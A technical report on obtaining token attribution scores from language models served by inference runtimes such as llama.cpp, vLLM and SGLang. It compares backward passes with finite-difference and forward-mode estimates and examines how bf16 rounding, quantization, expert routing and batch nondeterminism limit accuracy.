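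*llama/ggml*, a merged code contribution by the developer JohannesGaessler, added support for training language models. A correction to the instructions in llama.cpp's *examples/training* (2025) shows that an example program existed by 26 May 2025. The program turns off memory mapping, which reads weights straight from the model file, because the mapped weights would be read-only. It also switches the key-value cache to 32-bit numbers because an outer-product operation lacks 16-bit support.

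The backward pass in llama.cpp doesn't work reliably. *Misc. bug* (2025), a llama.cpp bug report opened on 30 December 2025, describes a crash with a one-layer model of 17 million parameters on a phone. The program loaded the model, then stopped while building the backward graph because it reached a tensor that shares memory with another tensor. Sharing memory in this way is harmless in a forward pass, but the code that builds the backward graph allows it for only five kinds of operation.

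The user claimed that the program had never worked properly, but the instructions packaged with a later build of llama.cpp describe fine-tuning as technically functional for 32-bit models on limited hardware. They add that it seems to work for Llama 3.2 1B with 24 GB of memory, and call the code very much a work in progress. One crash on a phone doesn't prove that the program fails everywhere, but the report was still open in May 2026. The project hasn't abandoned the code, since it fixed a memory leak there after the crash was reported.

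Even a working fine-tuning program wouldn't directly give token attributions. Fine-tuning computes the gradient for each row of the embedding matrix. If "the" occurs twelve times in a prompt, its row gets the sum of twelve gradients, and the separate scores are lost. An attribution program has to treat the embedding at each position as a separate variable. ggml lets programmers mark a tensor for differentiation, so this seems possible with custom code if the model uses only operations with backward rules.

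Tether Data's *An Edge-First Generalized LLM LoRA Fine-Tuning Framework for Heterogeneous GPUs* announced an extension of llama.cpp for LoRA fine-tuning, developed outside the main project. Tether Data says that it left the existing public interfaces unchanged and hopes to merge its code into the main project. LoRA training passes gradients back through frozen layers, so software that can train an adapter in the first layer already has most of what input attribution needs. But the announcement comes from the vendor and is about training, so anyone planning to use the extension for attribution should first check its gradients on a small model.

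### What the new vLLM tools expose

Several tools from 2026 give users access to the inside of a model while vLLM serves it. They all work during the forward pass.

vLLM-Lens is a plug-in that reads the residual stream or adds steering vectors to it. vLLM Hook captures hidden states, queries and keys, and can change hidden states. Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *vLLM Hook v1*, explain that users find out which states matter during development, without vLLM, and list them in a configuration file for the served model. That division of labour suits gradient methods, because the development copy can run backward passes and the served copy only has to apply the results.

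DMI-Lib, a system by Yu and colleagues, copies tensors into a separate GPU buffer and moves them to the CPU while the model keeps running. ORIGAMI lets developers write small programs that read or change values at eight places in a layer.

| Tool | Reads | Changes | Reported slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM-Lens | Residual stream | Residual stream | About 20%, reading one layer |
| vLLM Hook v1 | Hidden states, queries, keys | Hidden states | "Small" during decoding, no figure |
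| DMI-Lib | Most tensors, but not fused attention weights | Nothing | 0.4–6.8% in offline batches, about 6% in moderate online serving |
| ORIGAMI | Eight places per layer, including attention weights | Hidden states and some other values | 1.84% on average across nine programs and four models |

The slowdowns were measured on different models, machines and tasks, so they can't be used to rank the tools. DMI-Lib's offline figures, for instance, come from Hugging Face's software instead of vLLM.

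None of the four tools offers gradients, and another hook wouldn't be enough to add them because the underlying kernels have no backward rules. The research library nnsight gives access to activations and, in ordinary PyTorch models, gradients. Its vLLM version runs the model inside vLLM's engine, so it shouldn't be able to get gradients either.

Researchers want tools built for serving because they are faster. Blum and colleagues steered one layer of Llama-3.1-8B and measured the average time between output tokens. ORIGAMI increased it by 1.2%, nnsight by 154% and TransformerLens, another research library, by 443%. Nnsight and TransformerLens launch each kernel individually from the CPU, so they lose the benefit of CUDA graphs.

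In a test by its developers, vLLM-Lens generated 1,000 completions 8.1 times as fast as plain Hugging Face code, 10.6 times as fast as nnsight's vLLM version and 44.8 times as fast as TransformerLens. The developers had tuned vLLM-Lens on the same cluster, which may have helped its results. A newer version of nnsight matched vLLM-Lens on one GPU in a provisional test but was 1.9 times slower on four.

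Yu and colleagues found that an earlier version of vLLM Hook took 10 to 15 times as long as plain vLLM to produce the first token, even at one request per second, because it stopped to copy data and prevented CUDA graph replay. The new version keeps CUDA graphs by default, so those figures no longer apply.

Fused kernels limit what the tools can read. DMI-Lib can't capture attention weights that FlashAttention never writes out. ORIGAMI replaces the kernel with its own, FlashInspect, which exports every weight above a chosen threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.2 in the example with exponentiated scores of 6, 2 and 12. After the first block, which contains the scores 6 and 2, FlashInspect keeps both keys because their provisional weights, 0.75 and 0.25, are above the threshold. At the end it recomputes the weights from the full sum and drops the second key, whose final weight is 0.1. A provisional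 weight can only fall as the sum grows, so the method doesn't miss any key whose final weight is above the threshold. With prompts of 16,000 tokens, FlashInspect lowered throughput by 5.2%, while recomputing the weights separately lowered it by 19.9%.

Capturing all the saved values to run the backward pass in other software is possible in theory but unnecessary, because that software would need the model's weights and could use them to recompute the values itself. Moving the values off the GPU is also slow. When Yu and colleagues captured everything at 325 places, including attention patterns, while the model processed prompts, DMI-Lib's overhead rose to between 575% and 726%.

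### Embeddings as input

Estimating an embedding gradient from forward passes requires a runtime that accepts embeddings as input, because a slightly shifted embedding has no token index. vLLM accepts them in place of a text prompt if the operator enables the option at startup. SGLang has a similar input field, and llama.cpp accepts embeddings through its C API. Hugging Face's Transformers models also accept them, but anyone running those can usually compute the gradient directly.

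The user also needs the original embeddings to start from. Anyone with the model's weight files can look these up in the embedding matrix. Commercial APIs generally accept only text or token indices, so their users can delete or replace words but can't change an embedding slightly.

Tools that change activations allow the same kind of estimate inside the model. A user can estimate a directional derivative at one layer and position by adding a small vector to the residual stream there and comparing the outputs. vLLM-Lens, vLLM Hook and ORIGAMI can make such a change, but DMI-Lib can't.

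Prefix caching can invalidate these experiments. Runtimes often reuse stored keys and values when two requests begin with the same tokens. If the second request differs only in a vector added inside the model, the runtime may reuse keys and values from the unchanged run, so the vector has no effect at those positions. ORIGAMI doesn't yet support different interventions on requests that share a cached prefix. SGLang has required users to turn off prefix caching when they supply embeddings, because the cache identifies text by its token indices. Without the cache, every perturbed run has to process the full prompt again.

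## How many forward passes a gradient estimate takes

If a runtime accepts embeddings as input, users can estimate derivatives by changing the embeddings slightly and measuring the change in the target. Each change to the embeddings takes another forward pass, so the number of passes depends on how many derivatives they need.

### Forward and central differences

A finite difference estimates a derivative from the target's values at two nearby inputs. Let v be a direction in embedding space and h a small step size. The forward difference is

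[f(x + hv) − f(x)] / h,

and the central difference is

[f(x + hv) − f(x − hv)] / (2h).

The forward and central differences both approximate the directional derivative ∇f(x)·v, with errors of about (h/2)f″ and (h²/6)f‴ respectively, where the primes mark derivatives along v. In the earlier example y = ln(x₁) + x₁x₂ − sin(x₂), the slope along x₁ is 5.5. With a step of h = 0.5, the forward difference gives 5.446 and the central difference gives 5.511. Halving h roughly halves the forward error and quarters the central error, although rounding limits how small h can be.

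Estimating the full gradient this way requires changing each coordinate in turn. With n coordinates, forward differences take n + 1 passes, because every difference reuses the pass at x, and central differences take 2n. A prompt of 1,000 tokens with embeddings of width 8,192 has 8,192,000 coordinates, so the full gradient takes 8,192,001 passes with forward differences or 16,384,000 with central differences.

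A 70-billion-parameter model does about 140 billion operations per token. On hardware that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, one pass over this prompt takes about 0.35 seconds. Forward differences would take 33 days, compared with about 0.7 seconds for a forward and a backward pass.

### One direction per token

Token scores take far fewer passes, because most of them don't require the full gradient. Gradient times input for token t is gₜ·xₜ, which is the directional derivative along the token's own embedding. One can therefore estimate it by lengthening that embedding slightly and leaving the other tokens alone:

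gₜ·xₜ ≈ [f(x with xₜ replaced by (1 + h)xₜ) − f(x)] / h.

In the earlier example with the prompt "the dog was", "dog" has the embedding (2, 1) and the gradient (1, 1). Lengthening the embedding by 1% to (2.02, 1.01) raises the logit by 0.03. Dividing that by 0.01 gives 3, the same score as before. Computing all T scores takes T + 1 passes with forward differences or 2T with central differences.

Setting h = −1 in the same formula replaces the embedding with zero, and the result is

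f(x) − f(x with xₜ = 0).

Without a backward pass, gradient times input takes as many forward passes as token ablation with a zero embedding, and the two differ only in step size. Gradient times input therefore loses its main practical advantage over ablation, which is speed.

Using finite differences to estimate the slopes for attribution patching takes one run per model component, which is as many as activation patching needs to measure the actual effects.

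At each of its m steps, integrated gradients needs the slope along the direction from each token's baseline to its embedding. For T tokens, that takes m(T + 1) forward passes with one-sided differences or 2mT with central differences.

Gradient norms take more forward passes to estimate, because they depend on the gradient in every direction. One method is to move a token's embedding in k random directions whose entries are independent standard normal draws. For each direction v, the product gₜ·v has mean 0 and variance ‖gₜ‖², so the average of its square over the k directions estimates ‖gₜ‖². An identity in *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization* (Berahas, Cao and colleagues, 2019) implies that the fourth power of gₜ·v averages 3‖gₜ‖⁴. The variance of the square is therefore 2‖gₜ‖⁴, and the relative error of the estimate is typically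 √(2/k). With 50 directions, that is 20% for the squared norm, or about 10% for the norm.

The unsigned variant of gradient times input works the same way if one multiplies each random number by the matching entry of the embedding.

The table gives the number of passes for 1,000 tokens of width 8,192. The last column expresses the work with a backward pass as a number of forward passes, counting each backward pass as one forward pass.

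| Result | Forward differences | Central differences | With a backward pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full gradient | 8,192,001 | 16,384,000 | 2 |
| Gradient times input (signed) | 1,001 | 2,000 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients, 50 steps | 50,050 | 100,000 | 100 |
| L2 norms to about 10% | 50,001 | 100,000 | 2 (exact) |
| Zero-embedding ablation | 1,001 | – | – |

Scoring words or sentences takes even fewer passes. Signed gradient times input is additive, so lengthening all the embeddings in a sentence together gives the sum of their scores. A prompt of 40 sentences takes 41 passes. One more pass, with every embedding in the prompt lengthened, gives the sum of all the scores, which can be used to check the separate estimates.

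Another advantage of finite differences is that they take less computation than backward passes when there are more targets than prompt tokens. One forward pass computes the logits of the whole vocabulary, so the same 1,001 runs give every prompt token's score for every possible next token, provided that the runtime returns all the logits. Each backward pass gives scores for only one target.

### What caching and batching save

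With prefix caching, a run that changes token 600 can reuse the stored keys and values of the first 599 tokens and process only the remaining 401. With one run for each of the T tokens, the total number of positions to process falls from T² to T(T + 1)/2, or from 1,000,000 to 500,500 for this prompt. This halves the work in the linear layers but reduces the work in attention by only about a third, because the later positions, which most runs still have to process, attend to the most tokens.

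On the hardware assumed above, the 1,000 perturbed runs would then take about three minutes instead of six. Integrated gradients saves the same fraction because the runs at each step share that step's partly blended prompt.

Caching saves more when only the end of a prompt needs scoring. Suppose a prompt has 800 tokens of fixed instructions followed by a 200-token question. Scoring just the question means processing 20,100 positions with caching, instead of 200,000 without it. These savings require a runtime that can combine prefix caching with embedding inputs.

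Batching lets the GPU read the model's weights once for many runs, though the amount of arithmetic stays the same. This saves little time when each run processes 1,000 tokens, because each weight is already used a thousand times per read. Batching helps more with caching, since a run that changes one of the last tokens then has only a few positions to process. The runs are independent, so they can also be split across several machines.

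### Changing every token at once

One might hope to save passes by moving all the coordinates together. Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) draws a random direction u, measures the slope along it, and multiplies that slope by u. Averaged over N directions, the estimate is

ĝ = (1/N) Σᵢ [f(x + huᵢ) − f(x)] / h · uᵢ.

For small h, its expected value is the true gradient. But each coordinate's estimate also contains random contributions from all the others. For a linear target and normally distributed directions, Berahas and colleagues derive the expected squared error relative to the squared length of the gradient:

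E‖ĝ − g‖² / ‖g‖² = (n + 1)/N.

With as many random directions as coordinates, the error is typically as large as the gradient. Moving one coordinate at a time takes the same number of runs and has no error for a linear target. Getting the random estimate to within 10% of the gradient would take about 100 directions per coordinate, or 819 million directions in total for the example prompt.

Berahas and colleagues also ran 10,000 simulations on a linear function of 32 variables. The error was never smaller than the gradient when they used one direction, and it was below half the gradient's length only about half the time when they used 128, four times the number of variables. *Linear interpolation gives better gradients than Gaussian smoothing in derivative-free optimization* (2019) likewise concludes that averaging over random directions takes more work than interpolation, which solves for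 the gradient using as many independent directions as there are variables.

Token scores require estimating only the T numbers aₜ = gₜ·xₜ, which is a much smaller problem. Each run can multiply every token's embedding by 1 + hsₜ, where the sign sₜ is +1 or −1. The target then changes by about h Σₜ sₜaₜ. Multiplying each run's change by a token's sign, averaging over the runs and dividing by h gives an estimate of that token's score.

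If the signs are random, the other tokens add an error of about √(Σ aᵤ²/N) to token t's score after N runs, where the sum covers every token u except t. With 1,000 tokens and 1,000 runs, this error is about as large as a typical score.

An orthogonal design removes the error by choosing signs that make the other tokens' contributions cancel exactly. The signs can come from a Hadamard matrix, a square table of +1s and −1s in which any two columns agree in exactly half the rows. Here is a design for "the dog was" that uses three columns of a 4×4 Hadamard matrix. The true scores are 0.2, 3 and −2.

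| Run | the | dog | was | Change in logit, divided by h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | + | + | 1.2 |
| 2 | − | + | − | 4.8 |
| 3 | + | − | − | −0.8 |
| 4 | − | − | + | −5.2 |

For "dog", the signed average is (1.2 + 4.8 + 0.8 + 5.2)/4 = 3, and the other columns give 0.2 and −2. A random draw might instead give the rows (+, +, +), (+, +, −), (−, +, −) and (+, −, +). The changes are then 1.2, 5.2, 4.8 and −4.8, and the estimates are −0.8, 4 and −3.4, so the score of "the" has the wrong sign.

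A 1,000-token prompt can use 1,000 columns of a 1,024×1,024 Hadamard matrix. Leaving out the column that contains only +1s makes the unperturbed run unnecessary, because f(x) cancels in every average. The design takes 1,024 passes, more than the 1,001 needed for perturbing one token at a time.

This design uses every run to estimate every score. If each output carries independent noise, the noise in a score is about 45 times smaller than with single-token forward differences at the same h. However, moving all 1,000 embeddings makes the total change about √1,000 ≈ 32 times as long, so the linear approximation may fail at a smaller h. Reducing h by a factor of 32 to compensate would lose nearly all of this noise reduction. The design also can't use prefix caching, since nearly every run changes the beginning of the prompt.

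No design can recover 1,000 arbitrary scores from fewer than 1,000 slopes, but far fewer runs can be enough if only a few tokens matter. Suppose one token has a score of 30 and the rest are close to zero. With 100 runs of random signs, the errors in the other scores are about 3, so the important token stands out. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (Malladi, Gao and colleagues, 2023) cites research showing that, for gradients with this kind of simple structure, the number of runs can grow with the number of important directions and only with the logarithm of the total number. Another option is to score sentences first and then score only the tokens in the highest-scoring ones, but this can miss a sentence whose tokens' positive and negative scores cancel.

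### Tests on images

*On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting* (Cai and Wunder, 2024) proposes GEEX, which uses forward passes to estimate integrated gradients for image classifiers. For each query, GEEX picks a random point on the path from the baseline to the image and adds random noise to it. It multiplies the classifier's output by the noise (suitably scaled), averages over all queries, and multiplies the result by the difference between the image and the baseline. Neighbouring points on the path share information because GEEX doesn't estimate the gradient separately at each step.

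They used 5,000 queries per image. The table shows the average relative drop in the classifier's confidence as pixels are replaced by their baseline values, starting with the highest-scoring pixels. A larger drop is better. RISE, which also needs only the model's outputs, hides random regions of the image.

| Images | Values per image | GEEX | Exact IG | RISE | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
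| MNIST (digits) | 784 | **0.947** | 0.943 | 0.910 | 0.309 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothes) | 784 | **0.935** | 0.928 | 0.893 | 0.357 |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 268,203 | 0.795 | **0.881** | 0.766 | 0.400 |

GEEX matches IG on the small images, but 5,000 queries are a lot for 784 pixels. Forward differences can estimate the full gradient for such an image in 785 passes, so 5,000 queries would be enough for six steps of IG. On ImageNet, GEEX has only one query for every 54 input values and falls behind IG. Its score moved closer to IG's as Cai and Wunder increased the number of queries.

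GEEX's performance on photographs depends partly on the tendency of neighbouring pixels to belong together. Cai and Wunder blurred the noise so that adjacent pixels changed similarly, and they concede that this trades some correctness for usefulness. The entries of a token embedding have no comparable order, so blurring wouldn't help.

In *Forward Learning for Gradient-based Black-box Saliency Map Generation*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024) compared their gradient estimates with exact gradients using cosine similarity, which is 100% when the two point in the same direction and 0% when they are unrelated. Their likelihood-ratio method adds noise z to the image, multiplies the output by z/σ², where σ² is the variance of the noise, and averages over many noisy copies. The similarity was 11.4% with 10,000 copies and 20.5% with 100,000.

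The formula of Berahas and colleagues gives about 25% and 63% for a linear function with as many inputs as these images (150,528). One likely reason for the shortfall is that the likelihood-ratio formula uses the output itself instead of its change. If the output is 0.9 and the noise changes it by 0.01, most of each term is 0.9 times random noise, which averages out only over many samples. Subtracting f(x) first removes this problem. Another likely reason is that noise of a fixed size gives the gradient of a blurred version of the target, however many noisy copies one averages.

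Zhang and colleagues raised the similarity to 38.5% by adding noise to only a small block of the image in each run, which keeps most of the other pixels from contributing error. Perturbing one token at a time does the same for a prompt.

Despite the low similarity, the estimated gradients scored slightly better than the exact ones in every deletion and insertion test across four classifiers. For integrated gradients on a ResNet-18, the deletion score was 10.3 with estimated gradients and 11.9 with exact ones, where lower is better. Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement to smoothing. The result also means a good deletion score isn't evidence that an estimate is close to the true gradient.

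They also demonstrated the method on GPT-Vision, a model that answers questions about pictures. The model returned only text, so for open-ended questions they used a second, open model to measure how similar each answer was to the correct one, and took that similarity as the target. The scores are for regions of the picture, not words of the prompt, and the only evidence is a few example heatmaps. Tests on images are therefore only an indirect guide to token scores in a language model. Text is easier in one respect, since a 1,000-token prompt needs only 1,000 slopes for gradient times input.

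### Why training can use a single random direction

MeZO, introduced by Malladi and colleagues, fine-tunes language models with two forward passes per step. It moves all the weights in a random direction, then in the opposite direction, and measures the difference in the loss. It then updates the weights along that direction in proportion to the measured slope. It regenerates the random numbers from a stored seed instead of keeping them in memory, so training takes no more memory than inference. *AdaMeZO* (2026), a later method, builds on this two-pass estimate but uses a different update rule.

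Malladi and colleagues report that MeZO beat ordinary fine-tuning or came within 1% of it on 7 of 11 tasks with OPT-13B, a model with 13 billion parameters, while using a twelfth of the memory. MeZO took 20,000 steps, compared with 625 for fine-tuning.

That seems to conflict with the error formula. Their own analysis shows that an estimate from one direction has an expected squared length d times that of the gradient. Here d is now the number of weights, so with 13 billion weights, almost all of each step is noise.

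Training can still work despite this because each step only has to lower the loss on average. Random movement does little harm in directions where the loss is nearly flat, and errors from thousands of steps partly cancel. Malladi and colleagues show that if the loss curves strongly in only r directions, the slowdown depends on r instead of d. Measuring r for a large language model would have taken too much computation, so they rely on earlier findings that r is small in other networks and that fine-tuning can work with fewer than 200 trainable parameters.

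Attribution can't tolerate such errors, because each token's score is part of the answer. If 990 of 1,000 tokens don't affect the target, random changes to their embeddings are harmless, but random scores for those tokens make the attribution wrong. Later steps can't correct the errors either, since there is only one prompt to explain. Malladi and colleagues list saliency and interpretability among the uses they would like to explore, but their training results don't show that the estimates are accurate enough for either.

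### Forward-mode differentiation and checkpointing

Forward-mode differentiation computes a directional derivative exactly, without a step size. At a linear layer, the software computes both Wx and Wẋ, where ẋ is the rate of change of x, so one run takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary forward pass. The run doesn't have to save activations from earlier layers.

To compute gradient times input, forward mode needs a separate direction for each of the T tokens. Runs on the same prompt can share the ordinary values, so the total work is about T + 1 forward passes, as with forward differences. But forward mode also needs a derivative rule for every operation, and the kernels in serving runtimes generally don't have them.

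*Memory Savings at What Cost?* (Panchal, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier studies made these alternatives look better than they are by comparing them only with backpropagation that stores every activation. The paper adds backpropagation with gradient checkpointing to the comparison. The table shows results for fine-tuning a 4-bit Llama 3.1 8B with small adapters to sort news articles into four categories. Zeroth-order training estimates slopes from finite differences, as MeZO does. One petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations.

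| Method | Accuracy | Memory | Work per step (petaflops) | Steps | Total work (petaflops) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation with checkpointing | **94.2%** | 11.66 GB | 0.434 | **1,500** | **652** |
| Zeroth-order, 1 direction | 73.6% | **5.99 GB** | **0.289** | 8,700 | 2,512 |
| Zeroth-order, 10 directions | 86.7% | 5.99 GB (one at a time) | 2.887 | 8,400 | 24,250 |
| Forward mode, 1 direction | 80.5% | 12.21 GB | 0.432 | 4,800 | 2,074 |

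Zeroth-order training saves roughly half the memory in this case, but it takes almost four times as much work to reach a lower accuracy. Using ten directions narrows the accuracy gap but takes 37 times the total work of backpropagation. Forward mode saves no memory here compared with checkpointing.

Panchal and colleagues' results are less favourable to MeZO than those of Malladi and colleagues. On MultiRC, a reading test, Malladi and colleagues' best version of MeZO scored 63.7 with OPT-13B, against 71.1 for fine-tuning. Panchal and colleagues got 60.4 with MeZO on Llama, but 85.2 with backpropagation. The two studies used different models and trained different sets of weights, so the size of the gap depends on the setup.

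Backpropagation has an even greater advantage for attribution. One checkpointed backward pass gives exact scores for all the tokens, while finite differences take at least one forward pass per token. Saving memory is therefore a poor reason to estimate token scores from forward passes when a backward pass is available.

Lack of access is a better reason to estimate gradients from forward passes. Panchal and colleagues point out that users of a true black-box model often can't change its weights or see its loss, which rules out zeroth-order training too. Attribution changes only the input, so it can work with any runtime that accepts embeddings and returns the target's value.

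## How rounding and noise limit finite differences

A finite difference divides the change in the target by the step size h, so it also divides any error in the target by h. Smaller steps would give better estimates if arithmetic were exact, but on a real runtime, a very small step gives an estimate that is mostly rounding error.

### The best step size

Let f be the exact target along the chosen direction, and suppose the runtime returns each value with an error of at most δ. The forward difference then has two errors:

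- **Truncation error.** The formula treats a curve as a straight line. If the second derivative along the direction never exceeds M in size, this error is at most Mh/2.
- **Rounding error.** The two returned values can be off by δ in opposite directions, which puts their difference off by 2δ and the estimate off by 2δ/h.

The total is at most

E(h) = Mh/2 + 2δ/h.

The error bound, Mh/2 + 2δ/h, is smallest at h = 2√(δ/M), where its derivative, M/2 − 2δ/h², is zero. Both terms then equal √(δM), so the smallest bound is 2√(δM). Halving it requires reducing δ, the error in the computed values, to a quarter.

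For the central difference, the rounding error is at most δ/h, because the two points are 2h apart. The truncation error is at most Kh²/6, where K bounds the third derivative. The sum of these two bounds is smallest at h = (3δ/K)^(1/3), where it equals ½(9δ²K)^(1/3).

The error forms a V when plotted against the step size h on logarithmic axes. Purdue University's *Finite Differences for Optimization* puts the bottom of the V at a step of about 10⁻⁸ for forward differences in double precision, the 64-bit format used in scientific computing. Language models use number formats with much lower precision.

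### A logit near 20

Computers store a number as ±m × 2^e, where m lies between 1 and 2 and has a fixed number of binary digits after the point. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists 7 digits for bf16, 10 for fp16 and 23 for fp32. The first two formats take 16 bits per number and fp32 takes 32. Neighbouring bf16 numbers between 16 and 32 are therefore 16/2⁷ = 0.125 apart, so the neighbours of a logit of 20 are 19.875 and 20.125. Rounding to the nearest number causes an error of at most half the spacing, so δ is 0.0625.

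The table takes M = K = 1 for illustration and assumes that rounding the output is the only error.

| Format | Spacing near 20 | Best forward step | Error bound | Best central step | Error bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bf16 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.16 |
| fp16 | 0.016 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| fp32 | 0.000002 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.014 | 0.0001 |

For gradient times input, a step of 0.5 lengthens the embedding by 50%, which is not a small change. An error of 0.5 would also be more than twice the score of 0.2 for "the" in the earlier example "the dog was".

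A smaller step makes the estimate less accurate. Lengthening the embedding of "dog" by 1% raised the logit by 0.03. If the logit is near 20 and is rounded to bf16, the returned value either stays the same or jumps by 0.125. Dividing that change by 0.01 gives an estimate of either 0 or 12.5, while the true score is 3.

Yuan and colleagues report probabilities from a bf16 model that show this grid. One run gave the next word "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. The same question on a different system setup gave 46.64% and 46.65%. The difference between two words' logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, which comes to 0.125 in the first run and zero in the second. The logit gaps between the other listed words are also within 0.01 of multiples of 0.125, as expected for bf16 logits between 16 and 32.

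The size of the target matters as much as the number format. In the PyTorch forum thread *Gradients are different on single and double precision*, a user checked the gradients of a sum of 16,800 squared errors, which should come to roughly 25,000, using a step of 0.001. Neighbouring fp32 numbers are about 0.00195 apart at that size, so every estimate had to be a multiple of 1.95. The user got −1.95, 0, 1.95 and 1.95 where the exact derivatives were −0.48, 1.30, 2.96 and 1.12. In double precision, the estimates agreed with the exact values to within 0.1%. Summing the log-probabilities of a long answer can cause the same problem, because the sum can be large while each token's effect on it is small. Fetching the log-probabilities separately and adding up their changes in double precision avoids the rounding in the final sum.

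### Rounding before the output

Some runtimes return logits or log-probabilities as 32-bit numbers. If they convert the numbers from bf16 at the end, the extra digits carry no information. Even if the last matrix multiplication runs in fp32, earlier layers may still round. For example, if an entry of the residual stream is 20 and a block adds 0.05, the sum rounds back to 20 in bf16, and no later step can recover the 0.05.

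Rounding the final hidden state alone can make finite differences inaccurate. Suppose the logit is a sum of 8,192 products with a typical size of 0.1. Rounding to bf16 changes each entry by about 0.17% on average, and if these errors are independent, the logit is off by about 0.1 × 0.0017 × √8,192 ≈ 0.015. With that value for δ and M = 1, the best forward step and its error bound are both about 0.25, compared with 0.002 for true 32-bit accuracy. Errors that are identical in both runs cancel, but a perturbation changes many of the numbers in later layers, so their rounding errors differ between runs.

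Rounding can erase the perturbation to the input. In bf16, the significand m has a step size of 1/128. Multiplying an embedding entry by 1 + h changes m by mh, but the result rounds back to the original value unless mh is at least half a step, or 1/256. Since m is always less than 2, no entry changes if h is below 1/512, or about 0.2%. The perturbed prompt is then identical to the original, so every token gets a score of zero, or pure noise if the runtime's results vary between runs.

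Slightly larger steps change the direction of the perturbation, so the run measures the slope along an unintended direction. At h = 0.3%, an entry of 1.5 moves to 1.5078, an increase of 0.52%, while an entry of 1.1016 doesn't move. Sending the embeddings in fp32 helps only if the runtime doesn't convert them to bf16 on arrival. Halving an embedding (h = −0.5) is always exact, because it lowers the exponent e by one and leaves m unchanged. For a bf16 logit near 20 with M = 1, it is also the best step size.

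### Results that depend on the batch

Rounding makes a sum depend on the order of addition. In double precision, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains that GPU kernels split their sums differently for different batch sizes. On a shared server, the batch size depends on how many other people are sending requests, so the same prompt can return different logits at different times.

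The lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B 1,000 times, always taking the most likely token, and got 80 different completions. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

The forward pass of a language model normally gives exactly the same bits when the whole batch is the same, so the lab rejects the popular explanation that results vary because GPU cores finish in an unpredictable order. Someone who controls the server can therefore limit this variation in finite differences by running the original and perturbed prompts at the same batch size. Caching should match too, because some attention kernels process cached and new tokens separately. With blocks of 32 tokens, 80 cached tokens and 48 new ones then take up five blocks instead of four, which changes the order of addition.

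To measure how much the hardware matters, Yuan and colleagues ran four models in 12 setups, combining two types of GPU, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. For a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on a set of mathematics problems, over 90% of the answers differed somewhere between setups in bf16, compared with 2.2% in fp32. More GPUs and smaller batches tended to make the probabilities vary more.

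Several tools make results repeatable, but not all of them improve accuracy. With the lab's batch-invariant kernels, which always add numbers in the same order, all 1,000 completions were identical. A speed test took 42 seconds with these kernels and 26 without. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for SGLang that builds on this work. Such kernels remove the noise between runs, but they don't remove the rounding error in a bf16 logit, which is the same in every run.

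LayerCast, a patch to vLLM by Yuan and colleagues, is more useful for finite differences because it lowers δ. It stores the weights in bf16 but does all the arithmetic in fp32, and it takes 34% less memory than running everything in fp32. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compares LayerCast's matrix multiplications on three types of GPU. Where the results differed, the largest differences were between 3 × 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻⁶ of the output's scale, about four orders of magnitude below bf16 rounding noise. For a logit of 20, the upper figure would be an error of 0.0001, which would allow a forward difference with an error bound of 0.02 if M = 1. A whole model probably has larger errors than a single multiplication. Cooper and colleagues also built a replacement for LayerCast's linear layers that gives bit-identical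 results on all three GPUs and runs 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast.

NVIDIA GPUs often carry out multiplications labeled fp32 in TF32, a format that rounds the inputs to a 10-bit mantissa, the same size as fp16's. PyTorch's switch for turning TF32 off doesn't affect kernels written in the Triton language, which need their own setting. Another source of error is the chat template of Llama 3.2, which inserts the current date into the prompt. In tests that ran past midnight, up to 37.6% of prompts gave different outputs for this reason alone. A finite difference between runs on different days would therefore include the effect of the date.

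### Staircases, routing jumps and clipped outputs

Runtimes that round activations to 8 or 4 bits turn the target into a staircase. For example, let f = 5r(x), where r rounds x to the nearest 0.1, so the overall slope is 5. Starting from x = 0.32, a step of 0.02 crosses no rounding boundary and gives an estimate of 0. A step of 0.04 crosses one boundary and gives 12.5, and a step of 0.55 crosses six and gives 5.45. The step has to span many boundaries before the estimate settles near 5.

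The effect is less extreme in a real layer than in this example, because thousands of entries round at different points and their jumps partly average out. But many quantization schemes set the spacing from the largest entry in a vector, so changing that entry can shift the rounding of all the others.

Mixture-of-experts models have larger jumps. In each mixture-of-experts layer, a router scores feed-forward blocks, called experts, and sends the token only to the few with the highest scores. Suppose the router scores two experts 0.51 and 0.49 and uses only the first, which contributes 3 to the logit. If a tiny perturbation reverses their order, the router uses the second expert instead, which contributes 2. With h = 0.01, that jump of −1 adds −100 to the estimated slope. Halving h halves the chance of such a switch but doubles its effect on the estimate, so a smaller step doesn't remove the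 problem.

An exact gradient leaves these jumps out because it holds the choice of experts fixed. An estimate of what the token contributes with the current experts is therefore wrong if it includes a jump. The jump does belong in an estimate of what would happen without the token, which token ablation measures directly.

Interfaces can also degrade the values they return. Rounding log-probabilities to two decimals gives δ = 0.005, so with M = 1 a forward difference has an error bound of 0.14. Many interfaces list only the most likely tokens. If the target token drops off the list after a perturbation, the user knows only that its log-probability is no higher than the lowest one shown. A target that stays on the list in every run is safer. The difference between two listed log-probabilities equals the logit difference, up to rounding, because the softmax denominator cancels.

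### Which errors averaging reduces

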